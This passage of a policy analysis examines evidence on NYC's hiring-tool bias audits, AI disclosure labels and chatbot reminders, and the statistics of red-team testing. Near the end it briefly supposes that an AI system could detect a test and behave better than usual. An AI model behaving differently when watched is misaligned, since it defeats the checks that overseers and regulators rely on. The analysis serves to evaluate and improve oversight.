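These numbers can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use hiring software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have hidden a bad audit, or posted its audit where nobody could find it. Notices may also have seemed to be missing because employers can send them by email or post, and the students didn't submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*: outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation, because they don't know whether the law applies.

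Groves and colleagues found no data on how many employers use covered tools, so the compliance rate is unknown. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers were using such tools, but 9% if 200 were. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The evidence on the third step is clearer and discouraging. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. They had been trained to look for these documents, so ordinary applicants would presumably do worse. The researchers judged that none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant would also need to know how biased the human alternative is, which no employer has to disclose.

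Almost all of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were above 0.8. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists that year, and Wright and colleagues report from those interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. At least one employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. The high published ratios could mean that hiring software in New York was fair, but outsiders would also see high ratios if employers were hiding bad results. None of this evidence proves that they were.

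### What 116 published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the most complete collection of audits. Two of its authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits that the researchers could find. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

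In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that almost all ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If 3% of all ratios were low and they fell at random, about half of the audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. A journalist could use these data to report either that hiring software nearly always passes the four-fifths test or that most audits find a problem.

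Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets several employers pool their data, so a company can post an audit based mostly on other companies' applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which will give every group a ratio near 1 however biased the tool is.

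The larger problem is missing demographic data. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left some people out for this reason. Sometimes the auditor left out far more people than remained. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* more applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between

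*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

The lower end is the result if all the unknown applicants belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper end is the result if it selected them all.

In the city's sample audit, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and their reported impact ratio is 0.84. That ratio leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% (170 ÷ 640), if the software selected none of the 250, to 66% (420 ÷ 640), if it selected all of them. White applicants, the most-selected group, had a rate of 52%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

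When the researchers did this for the published audits that gave the number of unknowns, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants won't all belong to one group. When they spread the unknowns across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high to treat a published ratio of 0.84 as a pass.

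The audits are also a poor record of change. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the new reports used data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers posted the new report at the old web address, erasing the earlier one. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had. Auditors can also choose which data to include. One told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Impact ratios are therefore vulnerable to Goodhart's law. If the city had made rising ratios its test of success, auditors and employers could have produced them without changing any hiring decisions.

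### The state audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved issues such as audit quality, auditor independence and how employers had posted the results.

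These are potential violations, and several could belong to one company, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Researchers had also already identified the 32 companies because each had published something. The review showed that the department missed faults in documents it had, but did not estimate how many other employers should have published an audit.

The department mostly waited for complaints before enforcing the law, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. In June 2025 the commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that complaints were few, and that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The low number of complaints isn't reassuring, because applicants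 usually can't know whether a tool is covered and their complaints may not get through. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint instructions, better record-keeping and more technical help with reviewing audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list what it declined to do: find out why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law and gains from stricter enforcement. These refusals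 matter more than the promised improvements because they leave the department unable to learn whether employers it never hears about are complying.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. By November 2026 the city had also given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale. These changes could fix some of the problems the Comptroller criticised. The new division could also estimate how many employers use covered tools, if asked.

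The Council has also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. *Local Law 25 of 2026* assigns this work to the city's technology department, but the study covers only city employees, and the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

### What the law has achieved

The law's defenders have a decent case. Eleven firms had carried out published audits by late 2024, in a line of business that barely existed before. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the work had pushed clients to think about how they used AI. One said clients would first insist that they must have sent the wrong data, then come to accept the result. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the law, think it is most likely to do good by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools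 for New York jobs but kept using them elsewhere.

The public data may be even more valuable. Nearly everything critics know about the faults of these audits comes from documents that employers published because of the law. Other legislatures can now copy the audit requirement and add a register, a standard format and a rule for missing data. One of the auditors said that later attempts would be no better without a first one.

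Auditors have an interest in saying that audits help, and even if they are right, these benefits come early in the chain from the law to less discrimination. An audit market is an output of the law, and an employer that drops a tool goes back to some other way of choosing people, which may or may not be fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that the law should ultimately be judged by whether it reduces discrimination in hiring and promotion where employers use automated tools. They proposed that test after the law was in force, and a defender can answer that the law was meant only to create transparency. Since the Council never wrote down a test, neither side can show that the other has changed the standard.

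### The records the city needed before July 2023

To find out whether discrimination fell, someone would have had to collect at least four kinds of information before enforcement began:

- **Use of the tools.** The city needed to know which employers used which software, for which jobs, and how much weight they gave it. This would have supplied the missing denominator.
- **Selection rates at each stage.** For each group, this means how many people applied, how many the software passed, how many the employer interviewed and how many it hired. An audit of the software alone can improve while managers reject the same people later.
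- **The same rates without software.** Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an employer that gave up its tool became fairer.
- **The same rates outside New York.** Hiring changes with the economy and with each new generation of software, so employers beyond the law's reach would have had to stand in for the counterfactual.

All of this had to cover a fixed sample of employers, whether or not they later published anything. Otherwise, the published average could improve without any change in how employers treated applicants. For example, six of ten employers might have an impact ratio of 0.9 and the other four a ratio of 0.7. If all ten publish in the first year, the average is 0.82. If the four with low ratios don't publish in the second year, the average rises to 0.90.

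Employers might have refused to hand over their records, and the statute gave the city no clear right to demand them in advance. The city had a cheaper option that didn't need their cooperation. Researchers have long measured hiring discrimination by sending out pairs of matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, then counting the replies. The city could have paid for a round of these tests in New York and a few other cities in early 2023 and repeated it two years later. There was plenty of time for the first round, because the Council passed the law almost 20 months before enforcement began. However, the results would have mixed the effects of software with those of human screeners, and detecting a modest change would have taken thousands of applications.

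## Labels and reminders that tell people they are dealing with AI

Job applicants in New York have to look for an employer's bias audit themselves, but the European Union and California have passed rules requiring that people see a notice when they encounter AI. Some notices are labels on content, such as "AI-generated" under a picture, and others are reminders during a conversation that the user is talking to a chatbot. Both are much easier to test than a hiring law, because a researcher can show a notice to a random half of a few thousand people and compare the two groups a few minutes later. Several teams have done this, and most registered their plans first.

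### What the EU and California require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Organisations that publish *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) must disclose that the material is artificial. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, with some exceptions. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, completed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a note from a society for technology law, says the rules are meant to help people recognise AI content and so reduce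 the risk of deception.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, which people use for friendship or emotional support. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is artificial, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, however, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires it to always disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, the operator must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

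The statute doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. Because users can sue, Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to consider showing the notice even if most users would not be fooled.

An earlier draft of the law would have required the reminder for users of every age, at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to spend more time chatting. Legislators dropped the limits on rewards and kept the notices, so the final law does more to inform young users than to restrict the features that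 keep them chatting.

### Four aims for the same notice

A notice could serve at least four purposes, and each needs its own test.

| Aim | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Telling people the source | More people can correctly identify what comes from AI |
| Reducing false belief | People believe fewer false claims, without doubting more true ones |
| Reducing persuasion | AI-written arguments change people's views less |
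| Reducing emotional dependence | Users rely less on a chatbot, without becoming lonelier or more distressed |

The aims can conflict. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Labeling AI-generated media online* that a label meant only to explain how a picture was made should ideally not change people's behaviour, since many AI pictures are harmless. A label meant to fight misinformation should make people share the picture less. If an experiment finds that a label has no effect on sharing, that is a good result under the first aim in the table and a bad one under the second, so nobody can say whether the label works until an aim has been chosen.

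### Persuasion by a known AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who wrote it. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

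The AI label was very good at identifying the source. Of the people who saw it, 95% believed it, whereas only 31% of those who saw no author thought an AI had written the message. But it made no detectable difference to persuasion. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the estimated effect of the AI label, compared with no label, was an increase of 0.11 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.73 points to an increase of 1.96. Even at the favourable end, the label would have removed only about 18% of the messages' effect. (The wording "expert AI model" is more flattering than a legal label is likely to be, which may have helped the messages.)

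The researchers report no margin fixed in advance for judging whether 18% would be worth having. They drew two different conclusions from the same data, both reasonable. In the 2025 preprint, they argued that any effect they had missed would be too small to serve as the main reason for a labelling law. In the published version, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) wrote that even small effects may matter across large populations, especially in elections or public health.

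Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) fixed a margin in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 applied, they had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. About a third saw no label. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw a longer card that also disclosed and quoted the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion and hide that aim.

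They registered an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference larger than a set margin, in this case 3.7 points in either direction. An ordinary test only checks whether a difference can be distinguished from zero, so a small, noisy study can "find no effect" of almost anything. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. After statistical adjustment the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That interval is within the margin, so the label was equivalent to no label.

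The margin was fairly generous. It was 3.7 points, or 29% of the chatbot's effect, so a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence would still have counted as making no practical difference. A regulator might well want a stricter standard. The result would also have met a margin of 2.1 points, because the interval fits inside it.

Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it. They didn't need it to know they had been talking to an AI, since 98% or 99% of people in every group knew this, including the group with no label. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

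The longer card cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points. People who read it rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of the stated intent from that of the quoted instructions. They also required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, whereas real users could leave. The disclosure depends on campaigns honestly describing their instructions to the chatbot, and the campaigns whose chatbots most need a warning are probably the least likely to do so.

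Some earlier studies found that people judge text less favourably when it is labelled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But people's ratings of an argument's persuasiveness can differ from how much it changes their minds. The experiment also compared AI labels with human labels, whereas under a labelling law human-written text would normally have no label.

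### False pictures and true ones

Labels have been somewhat more effective at reducing false belief. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Participants saw real social media posts with AI-made pictures that fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. That would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A "manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label calling the picture both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34.

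The plain "AI-generated" label changed willingness to share a post by −0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second, and neither figure could be distinguished from zero. Participants were answering a survey about a single post, so people might behave differently on a real feed. However, some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first, and a crowded feed would probably not make it easier to notice.

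A stronger warning can convince people that a video is fake without stopping them from believing what it shows. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made videos in which a fictional local official appears to admit taking a bribe. In the second of three preregistered experiments, with 275 participants, they varied both the video and the warning shown before it. The table gives the share of participants who thought the official guilty and cited the video as a reason.

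| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a control version, background noise covered the confession, and 10.4% thought the official guilty on the basis of the video. So the specific warning helped a good deal but left nearly half of viewers relying on a confession that never happened. It also convinced people far more than the general warning did that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated it 1.88 for fakeness on average, compared with 0.18 after the general warning. Yet their average ratings of the official's guilt were almost the same, at 0.62 and 0.73.

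In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. Each condition in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 participants, so the percentages are rough. Clark and Lewandowsky also concede that people may have been playing along with a fictional story. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports the same pattern in two further experiments, in which a warning only partly reduced a deepfake's influence on judgments of guilt.

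The right-hand column of the table, which covers false warnings, matters just as much. When the researchers wrongly flagged a real video as a deepfake, the share of people who believed the confession fell by 24 percentage points. In their third experiment, which used a different video, the drop was only four points and could easily have been due to chance. A platform whose detection software makes mistakes will attach some false warnings, and these could help a guilty official by making people doubt a real confession.

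Correct labels can also make people doubt true information, because AI can write accurate text. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI label made both true and false news headlines seem less accurate, because readers assumed that an AI had invented the whole story. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes a study in which Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write accurate and misleading science posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Their label made the accurate posts less credible and the misleading ones more credible. This conflicts with the American results for pictures, and it would be unwise to base a policy on either study alone.

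A particular worry is that labels could weaken corrections of misinformation. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. It also cites a study of 554 people in which talking to a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, with a larger effect when participants thought they were talking to a human. Another study, cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, found that it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to a human. A label that weakens such corrections succeeds by the third test in the table of aims but does harm by the second.

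The balance of gains and losses depends on how many of the labelled posts are false. Suppose 1,000 people each believe a different AI-made post, and labels lead one in ten to stop believing it, whether or not it is true. If 100 of the posts are false, the labels remove 10 false beliefs and 90 true ones. If 600 are false, they remove 60 false beliefs and 40 true ones. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, notes in an MIT Sloan article that much AI content isn't misleading and much misleading content isn't made by AI. Missing labels could also do harm if people start to treat unlabelled pictures as verified.

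### Reminders for people who are attached to a chatbot

Most users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to AI. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that compulsory reminders may be useless for these users or even hurt them. Their reasoning, set out in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is that people in relationships with chatbots form strong attachments even though they know the chatbot isn't human. Many confide in it because, not being human, it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminders meant to weaken the attachment could therefore strengthen it.

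The researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. Someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may feel lonelier when told again that it is not a person. The researchers fear that a reminder could even contribute to suicidal thoughts. They point to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality. One death can't show that reminders cause such thoughts, and the researchers had no trial to cite. They do not oppose all reminders, but they want research on when to send them.

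The best experimental evidence on attachment modestly supports reminders. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 334 German university students exchanged answers to personal questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. About half believed the partner was human and half believed it was an AI. In both groups, some students received answers from a real person and others from a language model. Afterwards, students rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine drawings of two increasingly overlapping circles.

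Students who thought their partner was an AI ended with an average closeness score of 3.72, compared with 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human. But closeness grew during the conversation in both groups, by 1.03 points for those who thought they had an AI partner and 1.21 for those who thought they had a human one. Subtracting these gains suggests that more than half of the final gap existed before the personal questions began. The label made students feel less close at the start and did relatively little to slow the growth in closeness after that.

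The students also revealed about as much of themselves to a supposed AI as to a supposed human, which doesn't fit the idea that people open up more when they know nobody is there. But the study can't settle the argument. Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. They also compared people who believed their partner was human with people who did not, while a reminder in a companion app tells users something they already know. Finally, they measured closeness to a stranger after 15 minutes, which is only a proxy for dependence.

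There are good reasons to want people to depend less on chatbots. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a randomised study of 296 first-semester students, in which two weeks of daily chats with a supportive chatbot eased loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student did become less lonely. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries in which lonely people turned to chatbots and may have become lonelier as a result. These studies help to show that there is a problem, but neither tested whether reminders would reduce it.

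None of these researchers tested what SB 243 prescribes, a notice shown to children every three hours. The notice also combines a suggestion to take a break with a statement that the chatbot isn't human, and the suggestion might help even if the statement does nothing. Many heavy users may never see the notice. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night doesn't reach the three-hour mark.

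### What the laws will count

Neither law states what result would show that its notices had worked. Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the list of systems that Article 50 covers and report by August 2028 on whether to change it, but it doesn't specify any measure of the labels' effect on the people who see them.

A defender of Article 50 can reply that people have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, whatever they go on to believe. That is a good aim, and a simple criterion for it is the share of people who identify the source correctly. By that criterion, labels can help a lot on written messages but very little on chatbots that nobody mistakes for a person. They would matter more for a chatbot posing as human. When Kleinert's team presented language-model answers as coming from a fellow student, hardly anyone voiced suspicion.

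From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. They must also describe their safety protocols, but the reports will contain no personal information about users, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes. The number of referrals is an output, and it is hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because the software detects crises better, or because the company has more customers. It also does not cover the three-hourly reminders.

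Another part of the statute is more demanding, requiring operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", as quoted by the law firm ZwillGen. Legislators could also have asked for evidence about dependence, which researchers already measure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants rated each week, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

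SB 243 set a three-hour rule for reminding children that they are talking to AI before anyone had tested that timing on children. An operator that delayed the reminder during a distressing conversation, to test whether the delay protects a child, would risk breaking the law once the three hours were up. It could still run the test on adults, because the three-hour rule doesn't apply to them.

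## Red-team testing requirements

*Red-teaming* targets the AI system itself, unlike labels and reminders, which are aimed at the people who use it. Testers try to make the system fail, for example by getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice, so that its developers can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. The US military was using the term by the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and it later spread to computer security.

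A red team can look for faults, in which case finding one serious fault justifies the effort. It can also estimate how often a system fails, which a company needs to know before calling the system safe. Several governments now require or encourage red-team testing, but none of the main rules specifies what result would be good enough.

### From the 2023 executive order to the rules of 2026

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, dedicated teams usually do this with adversarial methods, acting as an attacker would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this definition was broader than the usual one in security, because it included flaws that don't involve security or an attacker.

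President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the US still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, according to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. A new order in June 2026 set up testing of models before release. The testing relies on companies' cooperation, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports, and the order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licences. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

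The European Union has a firmer rule. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

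Neither the article nor the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with it sets a pass mark. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the code, providers run evaluations such as red-teaming and then determine whether each risk is acceptable. The drafters deliberately left out numerical targets. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and said that the final version was not expected to have any either. The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work. The law therefore requires providers to test, but leaves them to make the first judgment about whether any faults they find matter.

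US states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before deployment, to disclose their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved (Reason Foundation, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds annual independent audits, but these check whether companies followed their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would make independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. In early December 2026, the Senate and House were still negotiating it, with a deadline of 5 January (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require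 independent AI evals*, 2026).

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The report argues that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, and that these disclosures can inform later laws. This is a sensible reason not to fix every detail in a statute, but later legislators will learn little from the disclosures unless the tests were designed to answer a definite question.

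### Six exercises and no stopping point

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of what companies were calling red-teaming. It compares six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention. For each, it covers what counted as success, who the testers were, what resources they had and what happened afterwards. It also surveys 104 research papers.

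The exercises had little in common. Crowdworkers and convention visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies described six or seven months of testing before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Others were told only to look for "harmful" behaviour. In 69 of the 104 papers, researchers studied only harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, so two teams could disagree about whether the same reply was harmful.

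All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed what the testers found, so this doesn't prove negligence. But Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether they had done so, because companies published so little about the fixes. No one had published which findings would have been serious enough to stop a release, either. A company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, and outside testers usually have no power to stop one.

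The 2023 order's definition of red-teaming left open which flaws the testing should catch, who should take part, how companies should report the results, and whether red-teaming is sufficient by itself. Feffer and colleagues listed questions to answer before testing starts, including what level of risk is acceptable and what criteria would make the exercise a success. They warned that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". They still wanted companies to do it, because in every case it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

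### What a clean result can prove

Suppose testers send a system *n* prompts and get no harmful replies. Let *p* be the system's true harm rate, the chance that a prompt of this kind produces a harmful reply. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

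Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three, from medical statistics, puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n when n tests find no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI, using AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, as an example. If a system gives no harmful replies to those requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is about 0.6%, or one in 174. If users then sent 100,000 similar requests, the system could give more than 500 harmful replies without contradicting the test. A company might accept that rate for crude jokes, but probably not for help with a weapon.

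An unsafe system can easily pass. By the same formula, a system with a harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. With a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 95%.

### How many prompts are enough

A regulator could instead ask how strongly a clean result favours one description of the system over another. Kaur compares an unsafe system, with harm rate *p*, and a safer one, with harm rate *rp*. The improvement ratio *r* is between 0 and 1, so *r* = 0.5 means that the safer system fails half as often. The chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n* for the unsafe system and (1 − *rp*)^*n* for the safer one. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*:

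[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no information, and a smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety. The regulator chooses a threshold τ (tau), the largest ratio that will count as adequate evidence, and works out the number of prompts needed to reach it:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]

With τ = 0.5, a clean result must halve the odds that the system is the unsafe one. Someone who began with even odds would end up thinking there was a one-in-three chance that it was unsafe. Here is the calculation for two harm rates, with *r* = 0.5:

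- **One in 100.** ln 0.5 / ln(0.99/0.995) = −0.6931 / −0.005038 = 137.6, so the test needs 138 prompts.
- **One in 100,000.** ln 0.5 / ln(0.99999/0.999995) = −0.6931 / −0.0000050000 ≈ 138,629, so it needs about 139,000.

Testing for a harm that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many prompts. Halving the odds is also a low standard for a dangerous system. Kaur would derive τ from the stakes, as 1/(*L* × *O*), where *L* is the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one, and *O* is the odds before testing that the system is unsafe. If *L* is 100 and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. The test then needs 915 prompts at the higher harm rate and about 921,000 at the lower.

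Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent trials is the most anyone can run, and concludes that no practical set of prompts is large enough to test for sufficiently rare harms. A company with a large computing budget could easily run more trials, but finding a million prompts that really differ from one another would be much harder.

A failure can also count in a system's favour. In 520 prompts, a system with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times, and one with half that rate between two and three times. Exactly one failure favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, compared with 14 to 1 for a clean result. This applies only when testers want to know how often the system fails. If the harm is catastrophic, one failure that testers can reproduce shows that the system can cause it, while a clean result doesn't rule that out.

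### When the trials are not really independent

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Test designers often write many variations on a few templates, and a system that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between replies within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles, to 1.1%.

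This problem is worse with human testers. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous reply, has completed only one trial. A second trial requires someone, preferably a different person, to start again from the beginning.

Readers often can't make the correction from published results. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which said that the model had failed on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't say how many of these were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of individual replies that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

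The prompts must also resemble what people will send in real use. Otherwise a system could pass every test and still fail on nearly every request of a kind the testers left out. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, though, so the test prompts may still resemble real misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. Even a perfect sample would give misleading results if the system detected the test and behaved better than usual.

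### Attack success rates

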